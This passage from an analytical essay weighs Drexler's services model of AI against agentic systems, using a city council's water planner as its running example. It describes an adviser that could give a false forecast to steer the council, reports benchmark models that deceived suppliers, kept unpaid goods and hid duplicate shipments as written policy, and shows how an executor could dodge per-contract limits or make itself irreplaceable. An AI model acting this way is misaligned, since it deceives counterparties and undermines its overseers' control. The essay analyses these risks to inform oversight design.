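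The published paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* finds that an AI adviser running on GPT-4 had no significant effect on the average business. Owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it.

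This supports part of Drexler's picture, because the owners chose which advice to follow and their choices affected the results. But it also weakens his inference that excellent options lead to excellent decisions, since a mixed set of suggestions left some owners worse off than having none. The results could also help Ngo's case, because a lender who knew that weak managers pick the wrong suggestions would have a reason to ask them to follow a better system's first choice.

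The trial used a 2023 model with small businesses, so it can't show how a council would treat a far more reliable planner. People might accept more of the advice as it improves, which would be sensible, but an outside observer couldn't tell whether they had simply lost interest in checking it.

Experiments can measure separately how much people follow advice and whether they seek it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers who make a forecast, may see advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. One part of the game measures how far they revise their forecasts when advice appears automatically. Another tests whether they get advice when doing so requires entering a code within a time limit. Participants could rely heavily on advice in the first part but seldom seek it in the second.

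A common measure of reliance is

*w* = (final forecast − first forecast)/(advice − first forecast).

Suppose the council expects demand of 120 million litres a day, the planner forecasts 100, and the council settles on 110. Then *w* is 0.5. A planner trained to make the council's final forecast accurate could learn to give a figure of 80, because meeting it halfway would bring the council to 100. The game includes a version of this problem, in which the adviser follows a fixed rule to counteract other influences on the participant. Under Drexler's proposal to optimise advice as if the client had already accepted it, the planner would forecast 100. Its advice would be true, but the council's final forecast would be 10 million litres a day too high.

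Clients also influence advice through the way they ask for it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) notes that AI recommendations remain highly sensitive to how people frame the problem, what information they provide and how they express constraints. A council that never edits a plan may therefore still have considerable control over it by writing the commission. It would lose that influence if it let the planner write the commission too.

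### Joining the planner to an executor

Some readers of Drexler's report raised a more direct worry than Ngo's. They pointed out that a service able to plan decades ahead would itself be powerful, and asked what would stop someone from connecting it to a second service that carries out plans and giving both access to the internet. The combined system would take little extra work to build and would act much like the general agent that the services model was supposed to make unnecessary.

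A defender of the services model answered that developers wouldn't have trained the combined system to pursue one long-range goal, so its behaviour would depend on the request. People could also read the plan before anyone carried it out, and check it using models of human approval. These are real advantages, but only for operators who keep the checks. Another reader thought Drexler expected senior decision makers to restrict access to such planners. This depends on fairly responsible organisations getting the planners first, which the services model doesn't guarantee.

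The vending machine benchmark is a small example of a planner connected to an executor, because the same model devises the strategy and writes the emails. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments and adopted this as a written policy. The models had a budget and a closing date, but their objective was to make as much money as possible. If they suspected a simulation, as Fable 5.2 did, they may have behaved worse than they would with real suppliers.

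An owner who had to approve the strategy first would probably have caught Grok's policy, since it was in writing. They could easily have missed the prices Opus invented during a negotiation, which might not have appeared in any plan. Separating planning from acting therefore protects the client better against bad policies than against bad conduct, so the executor needs its own monitor and limits.

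The council's limits would have to apply to totals as well as single actions. If the council let an executor sign any contract below 1 million without asking, the executor could build a 20 million pipeline in slightly more than 20 contracts. The council would also need some way to replace the executor. A council can revise a plan on paper whenever it likes, as Drexler says, but this gives it much less control if, after ten years, only the executor knows how to run the pumps.
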